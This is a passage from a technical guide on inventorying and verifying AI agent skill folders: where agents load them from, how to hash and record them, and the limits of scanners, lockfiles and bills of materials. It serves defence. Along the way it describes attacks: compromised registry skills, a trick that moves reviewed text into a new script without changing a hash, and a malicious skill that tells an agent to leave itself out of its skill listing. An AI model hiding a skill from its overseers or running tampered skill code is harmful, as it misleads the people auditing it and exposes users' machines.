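# Recording and verifying the skills installed in an AI agent

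## What a skill is and what an inventory must establish

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and calling online services. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and other files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or deploying a website. Anyone who can write a text file can write a skill, and people publish and download skills through public catalogues called registries. The agent follows a skill's instructions with the permissions it already has on the user's machine, so a new skill can change what the agent does without any change to the model.

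A skill inventory records which skills an organisation's agents have, on which machines, in which version and from which source. Organisations need one for the same reasons they need lists of ordinary software, to decide what to allow and to find every copy of a skill that turns out to be harmful. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one registry.

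### Inside the folder

Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only one file, a text file named `SKILL.md`. It starts with a short header in YAML, a plain notation for named fields, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The header must contain a `name` of at most 64 characters and a `description` of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Optional fields give the licence, any requirements such as internet access, and the tools the author would like the agent to use without asking.

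Skills have no dedicated field for a version or an author. Both can appear under `metadata`, a free-form set of labels in which the author may write anything. A skill can therefore keep the label "1.0" through any number of rewrites, and anyone can label a skill with a well-known company's name.

Besides `SKILL.md`, a skill can contain scripts, reference documents, templates, data or any other files. The worked example in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) is a skill for handling PDFs. It has two more instruction files, `reference.md` and `forms.md`, and a Python script that extracts the fields from a form.

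The agent loads all this in stages to save room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. At startup, it puts every skill's name and description into the context, which takes up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to match a description, the model opens that skill's `SKILL.md` and the full instructions enter the context; the recommended length in the standard is under 5,000 tokens. The model reads further files only if the task calls for them. In Anthropic's example, it reads `SKILL.md`, then reads `forms.md` for the form-filling instructions it needs, and continues with the task. When it uses the Python script, it runs it without reading the code, and only the output enters the context.

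The model selects a skill based on a sentence or two written by the skill's author, and it may act on the output of code it has never seen. An inventory that copies only names and descriptions has the same limited information, because it omits the instructions and other files, which contain most of what can do damage.

`SKILL.md` itself can also contain commands that run automatically. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an author can put a shell command on a marked line. If the permission rules allow it, the program runs the command and substitutes its output before the model sees the instructions. Anthropic's documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, also describes hooks, which are commands that a skill registers when someone invokes it and that run repeatedly, for instance at each file edit, until the session ends. A reviewer who reads `SKILL.md` only as prose will miss both kinds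 of command.

### Which agents read the format

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025, for Claude Code and its other Claude products, and published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, has since taken over stewardship of the standard. Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 compatible products in April 2026, and the number is probably higher now. They include OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and VS Code, as well as products for data analysis and healthcare billing.

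The same skill folder can behave differently in each of these products. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field that lists pre-approved tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. The same `SKILL.md` runs in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) on Anthropic's API, but with the user's full rights in Claude Code unless someone turns on isolation. Products also differ in what they accept as a skill. Claude Code treats every header field as optional, and if the header is malformed, it still loads the instructions, without a description. A scanner that looked only for folders valid under the standard would therefore miss skills that the agent can run. Because of these differences, an inventory entry has to name the agent as well as the skill.

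### Skills, tools, MCP servers and plugins

The word "skill" has a broader meaning in research than in the folder format. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition that determines whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. π is the policy, which maps the agent's observations and history to its next action or to another skill. T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface, which consists of a name, parameters and return values. In a `SKILL.md` folder, the description serves as C, and the instructions and scripts serve as π. The standard requires only the name from R and has no field for T, so the model has to judge from the text when it has finished. This loose format makes skills easy to write but hard to check mechanically.

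A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search or a file write. A skill may call several tools in a certain order and select among them as it runs. Jiang and colleagues compare a skill to a library routine and a tool to a system call.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for such connections introduced in November 2024. The server provides a structured description of each tool's inputs, and it may run on the user's machine or elsewhere. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* (2026) treats MCP as the standard for connectivity and skills as a way to supply the expertise that agents lack. The two can be used together. For example, a server might let an agent query a sales database, and a skill might explain how the firm wants its quarterly figures compiled from that database. Deleting the skill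 would leave the database connection in place, so the server needs its own entry in the inventory.

"Plugin" has meant two things. ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, connected the model to remote services through a declared list of operations. In Claude Code today, a plugin is a package that can include skills, MCP servers, hooks and additional agents. Adding one small configuration file to a skill folder is enough for Claude Code to load it as a plugin, so an inventory may still list the folder as a skill even though it can now start a server.

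A model's own abilities come from training and are not stored in a skill folder. Claude could already interpret PDFs before it had a PDF skill, but it was limited in manipulating them, and the skill supplied what was missing. SkillsBench, a benchmark that Jiang and colleagues cite, found that skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3. Removing a skill takes away the procedure but leaves the model's own knowledge intact, so an inventory of skills cannot list everything an agent can do.

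### Installed, enabled, loaded, invoked

"Which skills does this agent have?" has four different answers, and inventories tend not to separate them. The example here is a Claude Code session on one laptop at a hypothetical firm with 200 developer machines. The firm's figures are also invented, but the settings come from Anthropic's documentation.

| State | Meaning | Skills on the invented laptop | Where the evidence lies |
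| - | - | - | - |
| Installed | The folder is in a place that the agent reads | 12 | The disk |
| Enabled | No setting switches the skill off | 9 | Settings files |
| Loaded | The name, and usually the description, is in the model's context | 7 | The session's skill listing |
| Invoked | The full instructions have entered the conversation | 1 | The session's log |

The developer has set three of the twelve skills to "off", which leaves nine. One of these is "user-invocable-only", so the developer can start it by typing its name, but it does not appear in the model's listing. Another is in a subdirectory of the project, and Claude Code will not load it until the model works on a file there. The other seven are in the listing, and during the session the model uses one of them, a skill for deploying the firm's website.

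All four numbers are correct, and each suits a different purpose. Someone removing a harmful skill from the firm's machines needs the installed set, because a developer can re-enable a dormant folder with a keystroke. Someone reconstructing what happened in the session needs the invoked set. The states do not always nest. Claude Code comes with bundled skills that have no folder in the usual locations, and a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) can receive a skill's full text at startup without anyone invoking it.

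Once the deployment skill's instructions have entered the conversation, Claude Code does not read the file again on later turns. If a colleague corrects `SKILL.md` at three o'clock, a session that invoked the skill at two can keep following the old text, and deleting the folder does not remove that text from the conversation. But the agent runs a script in the same folder from the disk each time, so one session can combine old instructions with a new script, even if no version of the folder ever contained both. An inventory of what is on the disk therefore has to include times if anyone is to match it to what an agent did.

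### Five questions for an inventory

An inventory is worth relying on to the extent that its keeper can answer these:

1. Is the list complete?
2. Are the files the ones that someone reviewed?
3. Who published them?
4. Do the skills do what they say?
5. Can the record itself be trusted?

An inventory must first be complete, because later checks will not cover any skill it omits. This is hard because Claude Code alone takes skills from seven kinds of location, including the user's home directory, the project, plugins and the user's online account, and a developer may run several agents side by side.

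The second question arises because, as Li and colleagues point out, a user's consent is usually tied to a skill's identity and not to a particular version of its content. The author, or anyone who has stolen the author's password, can therefore rewrite the instructions after installation, and the old approval still applies.

A content hash closes part of that gap. A program computes this short fingerprint from a file so that any change to the file produces a different hash. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. For a folder, the program can hash every file, list the hashes with the file names in a fixed order, and hash the list. Some installers record the folder's hash in a lockfile, which lists what they installed and from where.

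If a folder's hash matches the one in the inventory, its files are, for all practical purposes, byte-for-byte identical to those hashed for the inventory. A match doesn't show that anyone reviewed the files or that they are safe. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which could be a line ending or new code that steals passwords. The hash also covers only what is in the folder, so if a script downloads and runs a program, the hash stays the same whatever the download contains.

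The third question is who published the skill, which a hash does not show. The usual tool for this is a signature, which depends on a pair of keys. The publisher keeps one key private and gives the other to everyone. The publisher uses the private key to compute a value from the skill's content, and anyone with the public key can check that the value fits that exact content and that the private key produced it. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key approved those bytes. It does not prove that the holder is the company named in the header, because that requires a trustworthy link between the key and the company. It also does not rule out that someone stole the key. An old version with a serious flaw keeps its valid signature for as long as people trust the key. Registries offer little help in linking keys to companies, since none of them ties publication to a verified identity,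 according to Li and colleagues.

Even an unaltered skill from an honest and known publisher can misbehave. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *No Attack Required*, tested 402 skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose public registry is ClawHub. They sent the agent ordinary requests, and 120 of the skills (29.9%) broke safety rules in their own texts. One smart-home skill required the agent to always confirm with the user before unlocking a door. The confirmation relied on a terminal prompt, which failed silently because an agent works without a person at the keyboard, and the door opened. The sample came from six domains, including cryptocurrency finance and cloud infrastructure, so the rate may not hold for skills in general. All 120 skills could still have had valid hashes and signatures. Checking whether a skill's declared capabilities match its actual ones requires reading the skill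 and testing its behaviour.

Finally, the inventory itself must be protected from tampering. If the invented firm stores each laptop's record on the laptop, an attacker who can rewrite a skill there can probably also replace the old hash in the record with the new one, and every comparison will then succeed. Keeping the record where agents and their users cannot write to it makes this attack harder, and signing the record exposes later edits. Neither measure corrects an entry that was wrong from the start, such as a hash computed after the folder was tampered with. A signature alone also doesn't stop an attacker from restoring last month's record, which is outdated but still validly signed.

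## Finding every installed skill and writing its record

To list an organisation's skills, someone has to know every place its agents can load them from, and these places differ between agents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents as released in July 2026. Nine of them load skills, and no two search exactly the same folders. Vendors change these folders between releases, so anyone relying on a list of paths should note its date.

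### Where skills sit

Most agents look for skills in their own folder under the user's home directory (written `~`), such as `~/.claude/skills` for Claude Code or `~/.gemini/skills` for Gemini CLI. Six of the nine agents read a shared folder, `.agents/skills`, in the home directory, the project or both. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, also searches `~/.claude/skills`, so a skill installed for Claude Code works in OpenCode too. A folder's name is therefore weak evidence of which agents can use the skills in it.

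Teams also keep skills in their code repositories, and everyone who downloads the repository gets them. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) counted 601 skills in 158 repositories, with a median of two each and a maximum of 28. *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. In 489 of them, someone had copied in a whole skill collection, and the largest of these had 1,382 skills. Project skills can also sit in subdirectories, and a developer who switches to another branch may get a different set.

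System folders apply to everyone on a machine. Claude Code, for example, reads skills from a managed settings directory that administrators control. Plugins add their own skill folders, and some products come with skills preinstalled. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, starts with 72 bundled skills in its home folder, so an inventory may list dozens of skills that nobody at the firm chose.

A scanner that checks only a fixed list of paths can miss skills in folders that users have added. OpenClaw, OpenCode and Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, let users name extra skill folders in a settings file, and OpenCode can also fetch skills from a remote address, so the scanner has to read these settings too. Hermes writes and edits skills itself after completing tasks, and each new skill leaves a folder on the disk that no installer has recorded.

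Hosted skills may have no folder on any laptop. When someone uploads a skill through Anthropic's API, every member of the workspace can use it. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* tells organisations that deploy skills across several Anthropic products to set up their own process for keeping them consistent. The same skill can therefore have different contents in a workspace, in Claude Code and in a Git repository, so the inventory needs an entry for each copy.

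Google offers companies a private hosted catalogue of skills for their agents. According to Google Cloud's *Skill Registry overview*, as of May 2026, a skill's owner can change its entry, and each revision is a fixed snapshot. An inventory should therefore record the revision as well as the entry. The service rejects uploads with structural errors, such as a missing `SKILL.md`, symbolic links or duplicate file names, but passing these checks does not show that a skill is safe. Google also supplies a built-in skill that lets agents create and search for entries, so agents may have uploaded some of the skills.

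### How symbolic links cause double counting

A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file or folder. A program that opens the link gets the contents of that file or folder. Some installers use links to save space and keep several agents on the same copy of a skill.

Suppose a developer installs a skill called `deploy-site` for three agents. The disk now has one real folder, `~/.agents/skills/deploy-site`, and links to it in `~/.claude/skills` and `~/.gemini/skills`. A program that counts every path ending in `SKILL.md` reports three skills. Across 200 machines set up this way, it reports 600 installations when there are 200.

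To avoid this, the scanner should resolve each path to its real location and count each location once per machine. It should still record the links, because they show which agents can load the skill. Deleting a link removes the skill only from the agents that use that path, while deleting the real folder removes it from all of them.

A scanner that skips links altogether makes the opposite error and misses installed skills. For example, a developer may keep the real folder in `~/code/team-skills` and put only a link to it in `~/.claude/skills`. Claude Code loads that skill, but the scanner will not find it. Copied folders, unlike links, are separate installations even if their hashes match, because someone can edit one without changing the other.

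### Five ways to find skills

An inventory can draw on five kinds of source, each with its own gaps.

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | What it may list wrongly |
| - | - | - | - |
| Scanning machines | Skill folders on disk, whoever put them there | Hosted skills, unlisted folders, machines without the scanner | Linked folders counted twice, sample folders that no agent loads |
| Reading lockfiles | Skills that an installer recorded, with their source | Skills that someone copied or wrote by hand | Skills that someone deleted without using the installer |
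| Querying a platform's administration interface | Skills uploaded to that platform | Skills on laptops and on other platforms | Uploads that no agent uses any more |
| Reading usage logs | Skills that agents used, including some since deleted | Skills that nobody has used, and uses that the product did not log | Past skills, if the reader takes them for current ones |
| Asking the agent | Skills whose names are in the model's context | Skills that are switched off, overridden or not yet loaded | Names that the model makes up |

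A machine scan has the widest reach on laptops. StepSecurity, which sells software-security tools, makes Dev Machine Guard, a scanner for macOS, Windows and Linux. There seems to be no independent test of it, so this description relies on the company's own account. StepSecurity's *Agent Skills* says the scanner searches the shared home folder, agent-specific folders, project folders and plugins for Claude Code and Codex. It also reads the lockfile of the skills.sh installer and finds Claude Code commands, which are Markdown files outside the skill format. When an installer has linked one folder into several places, the scanner reports a single installation.

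For each skill, the product's dashboard shows which agents can load it, where it came from and which machines have it. It also shows whether the skill has scripts, hooks or shell commands that run on loading. A usage column gives the counts that Claude Code keeps on each machine. A dash means that no usage record exists, which is different from zero uses.

The hash column covers only `SKILL.md`, so the hash stays the same if an attacker changes a bundled script. Skills without a known source carry the label "Authored on device", although the documentation says that someone may have copied or downloaded them. The documentation does not mention folders that users add in an agent's settings, or state what share of skills the scanner finds.

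Ray (2026), writing for StepSecurity in *Dev Machine Guard Now Inventories AI Agent Skills on Developer Machines*, argues for such a scan because device-management tools list applications and package allowlists control software packages, while a skill is just a folder that can arrive in a zip file from a colleague. That argument is sound. Ray also promises that, after news of a malicious skill, searching for its name will give the exact list of affected machines. This can be true only for machines that the scanner covers, and only if no other skill has the same name.

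Finding a skill is a separate task from judging whether it is safe. Mondoo's *Know what your AI agents are running* describes a scanner for at least 19 agents that hashes each skill file and looks up the hash in the company's database of known threats. The scanner shows any skill not in the database as clean, so it would pass a new malicious skill or a known one with a single character changed.

Lockfiles cover fewer skills than a scan, but they record the source at the time of installation, which is hard to recover later. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a discussion among Claude Code users about skills shared as copied snapshots, which lose their original repository, path and version. A scan can find such a folder but may not reveal where it came from.

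A platform's administration interface should list every skill uploaded to it, but may not show which ones agents use. Anthropic says its Skills API has no usage analytics and advises firms to have their own applications log which skills each request includes.

Usage logs can reveal skills that a scan missed, such as one installed and deleted between two scans. The logs should record file reads in skill folders as well as skill invocations, because Yan and colleagues found that models often read a skill's files directly instead of invoking the skill through the dedicated tool.

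*Harnessing Agent Skills* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate record for each run of an agent, called a Runtime Skill Bill of Materials. It would list the skills that the model could select, those that became active and the versions involved. Existing products record parts of this, but the complete record is still a proposal. The paper warns that incomplete records can give false assurance. Even a complete record would not prove that the agent followed a skill, since an agent can read instructions without carrying them out.

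Asking the agent "Which skills do you have?" takes the least effort, but the agent could leave out a skill it still uses, because its answer depends on what the surrounding program puts in the model's context. In Yan and colleagues' tests of Claude Code version 2.1.283, a project skill disappeared from the model's listing when a skill in the user's home folder had the same name. The models still read the project skill's files in 29.2% of runs.

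Claude Code also limited the length of the listing, by default to 8,000 characters for two of the models in the study and 6,000 for the third, Opus 5. With the two skills under test installed, 95.8% of the listings for Opus 5 would have lost at least one description, so the researchers raised the limit for their experiment.

There seems to be little direct evidence on how accurately agents list their own tools or skills. The nearest figure, from the same study, covers runs where a similar skill took the place of the one the user had installed. The agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of them. Nobody had asked the agent to name it, so this measures what agents volunteer and is weak evidence of how well they would answer a direct question. Until someone tests that, an agent's list is useful as a lead. If it names a skill that no other source has, someone should look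 for the folder. A skill missing from the list may still be installed, and a malicious skill could even instruct the agent to leave it out.

### Estimating what both sources missed

When two methods search the same machines, the overlap between the skills they find gives a rough estimate of how many skills both missed. As an invented example, suppose the firm tries this on ten laptops.

A scan of a firm's laptops finds 120 skill installations. The lockfiles on those laptops list 90, of which 75 also appear in the scan. Another 45 appear only in the scan and 15 only in the lockfiles, so the firm knows of 75 + 45 + 15 = 135 installations.

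The scan found 75 of the 90 skills in the lockfiles, or about 83%. If it found the same share of all skills, then its 120 are 83% of the total:

120 ÷ (75 ÷ 90) = 120 × 90 ÷ 75 = 144

By this estimate, 144 skills exist, nine of which neither source found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish are in the next. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance gives this estimate a standard error of about four, so the number missed could easily be three or fifteen.

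The method assumes that all the listed skills are real, that the firm has matched them correctly and that the two sources err independently, meaning the scan is equally likely to find a skill whether or not it is in a lockfile. The last assumption is usually false. An installer that writes a lockfile also tends to put skills in standard folders, which scanners search first. Skills that people copy by hand are in no lockfile and can end up anywhere. The scan's 83% success rate on lockfile skills is then too high for the others, so the estimate of 144 is too low.

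Suppose the scan finds only 60% of the skills that are in no lockfile. It found 45 of these, so there are 45 ÷ 0.6 = 75. With the 90 in the lockfiles, the total is 165, and the firm has missed 30 skills instead of nine.

The sources can depend on each other more directly if the scanner reads the lockfiles, as StepSecurity's does with the skills.sh lockfile. If the firm's scanner added every lockfile entry to its results, it would report 135 skills, including all 90 in the lockfiles. The estimate would then be 135 × 90 ÷ 90 = 135, implying that no skills were missed, even though the scanner had searched no new folders. The firm should therefore compare the lockfiles only with skills that the scanner found on disk.

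The estimate can also be too high. If ten of the 15 skills that only the lockfiles list are left over from deleted folders, the lockfiles have 80 real entries and the estimate falls to 120 × 80 ÷ 75 = 128, with three skills missed. The estimate also rises if the sources use different names for the same skill, because the overlap then looks smaller than it is.

Neither source covers hosted skills, so the estimate leaves them out. Once the firm has removed stale entries and checked the matches, it should usually treat the estimate as an underestimate. The unmatched entries are at least as useful as the estimate, because the firm can look up the 15 skills that the scan did not find and learn whether they are gone or whether the scanner needs another folder on its list.

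### What to record

Anthropic recommends that firms record five things about each skill:

- its purpose
- its owner
- the version they have deployed
- its dependencies, such as packages and MCP servers
- its evaluation status, with the date and results of the last test

These five fields suit a catalogue of approved skills. A manager can see from them what a skill is for and whom to ask about it. But if the firm's deployment skill turns out to steal passwords, the fields don't show which laptops have it, which agents can load it, or whether the copy on a given laptop is the one that someone reviewed. Anthropic's guide doesn't list a checksum among the fields, though elsewhere it advises firms to compute checksums of reviewed skills and verify them at deployment.

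A fuller record keeps these five and adds the following.

| Field | Question | What to enter |
| - | - | - |
| Stable identifier | Are these two entries the same skill? | An identifier that stays the same when the skill's name or content changes |
| Source | Where did this copy come from? | Repository and folder, plugin, hosted workspace, or "unknown" |
| Version | Which release is this? | A commit or revision identifier, plus the author's label if there is one |
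| Hash | Is this the same content? | A hash of the whole folder, with the method |
| Scope | Where does it apply? | Personal, project, system, plugin or hosted workspace, with the exact path |
| Agents | Which agents can load it? | Every product on that machine that reads the path |
| Owner | Who is responsible for it? | A team or person at the firm, who may not be the author |
| Dependencies | What else does it need? | Packages, services, MCP servers and other skills |
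| Executable content | Can it run code? | Scripts, hooks and commands in `SKILL.md`, each noted separately |
| Review status | Has anyone approved this content? | The reviewer, date, result and hash |
| First and last seen | When was it there? | The times of the first and latest scans that found it |

Skill authors often omit a version label. Jia and colleagues found one in only 20.12% of the 1.43 million public skills they examined. For a skill in a hosted workspace, the record should also include whether the agent requests a fixed version. Under Anthropic's API, a request that doesn't specify a version gets the latest one, so a colleague's upload can immediately change what an agent runs.

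The skill's header is a poor source for the dependencies field. Only 1.40% of the skills in the same study had a header field that could list dependencies, although 36.60% depended on a package, a service or another skill. A skill can also bring in packages through the skills it depends on. For example, `windows-95-web-designer` declared no packages and depended on only three skills, but tracing those skills' dependencies led to 1,754 packages. A record that covers only direct dependencies should be labelled that way.

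A skill with only a `SKILL.md` file can still contain shell commands or register hooks, so searching for script files is not enough to tell whether a skill can run code. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* found that 85.5% of 601 skills had none of the usual extra folders for scripts, references or assets.

A skill's record has to list its security review separately from its evaluation and tie the review to the hash of what the reviewer read. Evaluation, as Anthropic uses the word, tests whether a skill activates for the right requests and produces good results, so a skill that builds excellent slides but also copies them to a stranger's server could pass.

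"Last seen" records when a scan last found a skill. If a laptop has been switched off for three weeks, its skills will have an old date but may still be installed. A scan that reaches the laptop and finds a skill's folder gone should record a separate removal time.

### Why a name is a poor identifier

Anyone can give a skill any name. Of the 1.43 million skills that Jia and colleagues examined, 58.73% shared a name with at least one other. The content differed for 99.31% of the shared names, so these skills were seldom copies of one popular skill. The sample consists of public skills on GitHub, and a single firm may have far fewer shared names. But even one can lead a security team to remove the wrong skill.

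In 11.57% of the skills, the name in the header differed from the folder name. A program that reads the header and one that reads the folder name would list such a skill under different names.

Name collisions can also affect which skill an agent runs. Yan and colleagues cite a public report by a developer who asked for a project's `self-improvement` skill. The agent instead used a personal copy with the same name, meant for a different repository, and the developer found out only from the output. When a personal skill and a project skill share a name, Claude Code uses the personal one, Gemini CLI and the Copilot command-line tool use the project's, and Codex lists both. A developer who uses Claude Code and Gemini CLI on the same project can therefore get two different skills under one name.

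Each skill needs an identifier that stays the same when the skill is edited, which rules out a content hash. The repository and folder together work well for a skill from a repository, as long as neither moves. If someone wrote the skill on a laptop, the inventory can assign it an arbitrary, permanent number. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a study of the public registry ClawHub, similarly matched listings by a stable internal identifier and used the readable name only to locate a page.

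StepSecurity's scanner gives each skill a "canonical key", such as `local:imagegen` in the documentation. The key appears to be the source type followed by the skill's name. If so, two unrelated skills called `imagegen`, written by different developers, would share one entry with two hashes. The dashboard would show them as different copies of one skill, and someone would have to open both to see that they are unrelated.

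### One full record

This record describes the deployment skill on one of the invented firm's laptops. All the values are invented, and the hash and commit are shortened.

```yaml
skill:
  identifier: skill-0042
  name: deploy-site
  purpose: publish the firm's website
  owner: web platform team
  source: Git repository example-firm/agent-skills, folder deploy-site

version:
  commit: 7c1e90b
  author's label: "1.0"
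  folder hash: SHA-256, begins a41f09d2
  executable content: one script, one shell command in SKILL.md, no hooks
  dependencies: npm package rimraf, MCP server "hosting", no other skills
  security review: approved by J. Okoro on 14 September 2026
  evaluation: passed on 15 September 2026, five test requests

installation:
  device: laptop-117
  scope: personal
  real path: ~/.agents/skills/deploy-site
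  link: ~/.claude/skills/deploy-site
  agents: Pi (real path), Claude Code and OpenCode (link)
  state in Claude Code: enabled
  found by: machine scan and lockfile
  first seen: 16 September 2026, 09:10 UTC
  last seen: 5 October 2026, 09:04 UTC
```

The record has three parts because its contents change at different rates. If 40 laptops have the same version of `deploy-site`, the inventory needs one skill entry, one version entry and 40 installation entries. When the team changes the script, the new content gets its own version entry with an empty review field, so the approval of 14 September does not carry over.

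The developer may have installed the skill only for Claude Code, but the agents field has three names because two other agents can also load it. Pi, a small open-source coding agent, reads the shared folder, and OpenCode reads Claude Code's folder. If the developer deleted the link, Pi could still load the skill.

### Bill-of-materials formats

Organisations that already track their software often use a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. An organisation that records its skills in either format can use existing tools to store, compare and search the lists.

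Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires each file to name the format and the version of the specification. It also recommends a unique serial number for every file that a tool generates, even if the contents haven't changed. The serial number would let the firm tell Monday's inventory export from Tuesday's.

Both formats have fields for a component's name, version, hash, supplier and dependencies, but neither has a standard way to record that a component is a skill, that Claude Code loads it through a link or that its `SKILL.md` contains a shell command. In CycloneDX, a firm can add such facts as properties, which are name-value pairs that it chooses itself. Other tools will keep the properties but cannot interpret them unless both sides have agreed on the names.

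The usual programs for generating these lists also work poorly on skills. They look for package manifests, the files in which ordinary software declares what it needs, but a skill may mention a package only in a sentence of its instructions. Jia and colleagues tested five of these programs on 500 skills and scored each by F1, which combines the share of reported dependencies that are right with the share of real dependencies that the program found. A perfect score is 1. For packages alone, the five programs scored between 0.40 and 0.58, and none could extract dependencies on other skills or on services.

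A tool that Jia and colleagues built for the purpose scored 0.95 across all three kinds of dependency. They also built the benchmark, so others need to confirm the result. The tool writes its output in the SkillBOM format, which treats each skill as a component with its own identifier and can record that a skill uses a service. It can import and export both CycloneDX and SPDX. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) takes the simpler approach of generating a skill bill of materials directly in CycloneDX.

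The wider standards do not yet fully cover AI agents. *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives an example of a bill of materials for a whole agent. OWASP marks the specification as work in progress and is still defining how to extend SPDX in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in an update to the minimum elements for software bills of materials, applies those elements to all software and adds that AI systems may need more.

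For now, a firm should keep its own record as the master copy and export the parts that fit in a bill of materials. A bill of materials describes what a product contains and was not designed to track which of 200 laptops had a skill at nine o'clock on 5 October. If the firm exports only the standard fields, it should include the stable identifier as a property, so that someone who finds a suspicious component in the export can trace it to the full record and the machines.

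## Checking that skill files have not changed

Hashing a folder requires rules for which files to include, in what order, and which of their properties to cover, because a folder is not a single sequence of bytes as a file is. A program that checks a laptop's copy of a skill against the folder hash in the inventory has to use the same rules as the program that computed that hash.

Hashing a ZIP archive of the folder is an unreliable way to check whether its files have changed. Salát points out in *Fingerprinting AI Agent Skills* that ZIP files contain timestamps and that different tools order and compress the same files differently, so two archives of identical files can have different hashes. An archive's hash can confirm that a download is intact, but checking the files after they are unpacked requires a hash of the folder itself.

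### Hashing a folder step by step

A sound procedure has eight steps:

1. Find the skill's real folder, in case the agent reaches it through a link.
2. List every file in the folder and its subfolders, including hidden files. Stop at anything unreadable and at any symbolic link.
3. Write each file's path relative to the skill folder, with forward slashes and one standard form for accented letters. Stop if two files end up with the same path.
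4. Sort the paths by their bytes.
5. Hash the exact bytes of each file with SHA-256.
6. Write one entry per file with its executable setting, path and hash, and put a separator between them that cannot occur in a path.
7. Hash the whole list of entries. The result is the folder hash.
8. Compare it with the stored value. Block the skill if the two differ, if the stored value is missing or if any earlier step failed.

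The inventory should store a version number for these rules next to each hash, because changing the rules changes the hashes of unmodified folders.

### How careless rules go wrong

The same path can look different on different systems. Windows separates folders with a backslash, and macOS may store "é" as two characters where Linux stores one. A program that hashes paths as it finds them can report a change when someone has only copied the skill to another computer.

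The sorting rule can also cause false alarms. The documentation for Skills CLI, Vercel's installer for skills from skills.sh and elsewhere, describes an alphabetical sort, which puts `scripts/run.sh` before `SKILL.md`. *skill 0.7.0*, a rewrite of that installer in another programming language, sorts by bytes, which puts capital letters first, so `SKILL.md` comes before `scripts/run.sh`. Going by their published code, the two programs would give the same folder different hashes, although both store the result in the same field of the same lockfile. An alphabetical sort can also vary between computers with different language settings.

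Both programs also feed each file's path and content into the hash with nothing in between, so an attacker can change a skill without changing its hash. Suppose a reviewer approves a skill whose only file, `SKILL.md`, ends with the text `tools/run.sh` and a few shell commands that look like an example. The attacker then removes that ending and puts the commands into a real file named `tools/run.sh`. The program now hashes the name `SKILL.md`, the shortened text, the name `tools/run.sh` and the commands, which together are the same bytes as before. The hash therefore matches even though the skill has gained a script. This works only for someone who could plan the reviewed text, such as the skill's author.

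The hashing code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nvflare.tool.agent.skill_manifest* (2026) separates paths and file contents by adding a null byte, a byte with the value zero, after each one. This defeats the trick for ordinary text, but files can also contain null bytes, so an attacker could prepare one file that gives the hash function the same bytes as several files. Salát instead hashes each file first and combines those hashes, which all have the same length, so the boundaries between them are always clear.

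The same skill file can have different bytes on a Windows laptop and a Mac even though nobody has edited it. Windows programs often end a line with two characters where other systems use one, and Git can convert between the two when it downloads a repository. The package *integrity* (2026), part of an open-source skill installer called gskill, converts text files to the one-character form before hashing them. This prevents false alarms from converted line endings, but it also hides a change that can matter, because a Linux shell script can stop working if someone saves it with Windows line endings. It is safer to hash the exact bytes and switch off Git's conversion for skill folders with a `-text` rule in the repository's `.gitattributes` file.

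On macOS and Linux, each file has a setting that allows the system to run it as a program. Git and *integrity* include this setting in their folder hashes, while *skill 0.7.0* and Salát's method leave it out, so their hashes stay the same if someone makes a data file executable. A hash that included every permission and timestamp would differ between laptops for harmless reasons. Windows has no equivalent setting, so a firm that uses Windows alongside macOS or Linux needs two hashes, one that includes the setting and one that leaves it out.

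Links inside the folder also need a rule. *skill 0.7.0* skips them, so someone can add a link to a skill without changing its hash. NVIDIA's code stops with an error when it finds a link, which is better because the linked content can be outside the folder and can change while the folder stays the same.

Many tools leave files that normal use creates out of the hash. Skills CLI ignores folders named `.git` and `node_modules`, the latter of which holds installed JavaScript packages. NVIDIA ignores the compiled files that Python writes when it runs a script. Without these exceptions, running a skill could change its hash. But the ignored files can contain code that runs, and an attacker can alter them without changing the hash. A JavaScript program loads packages from `node_modules`, and Python can run a compiled file in place of the source that a reviewer read.

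Salát doesn't filter out files such as `.DS_Store`, which macOS creates when someone opens a folder in its file browser. The hash then changes even though the skill hasn't. A firm can still check every file, with fewer false alarms, if it runs skills from a folder that neither the agent nor the user can write to.

A checking program also has to treat its own failures as mismatches. *skill 0.7.0* reads a damaged `skills-lock.json` as an empty one. A check that goes through the lockfile entry by entry would then find nothing to compare and report success. The next installation writes a new lockfile that contains only the new skill, so the old hashes are lost. *integrity* returns an error if the folder is missing or the check fails for any other reason. In a custom check, Python's usual function for walking through a folder silently skips subfolders it cannot read, unless it is set to report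 errors.

### One changed character

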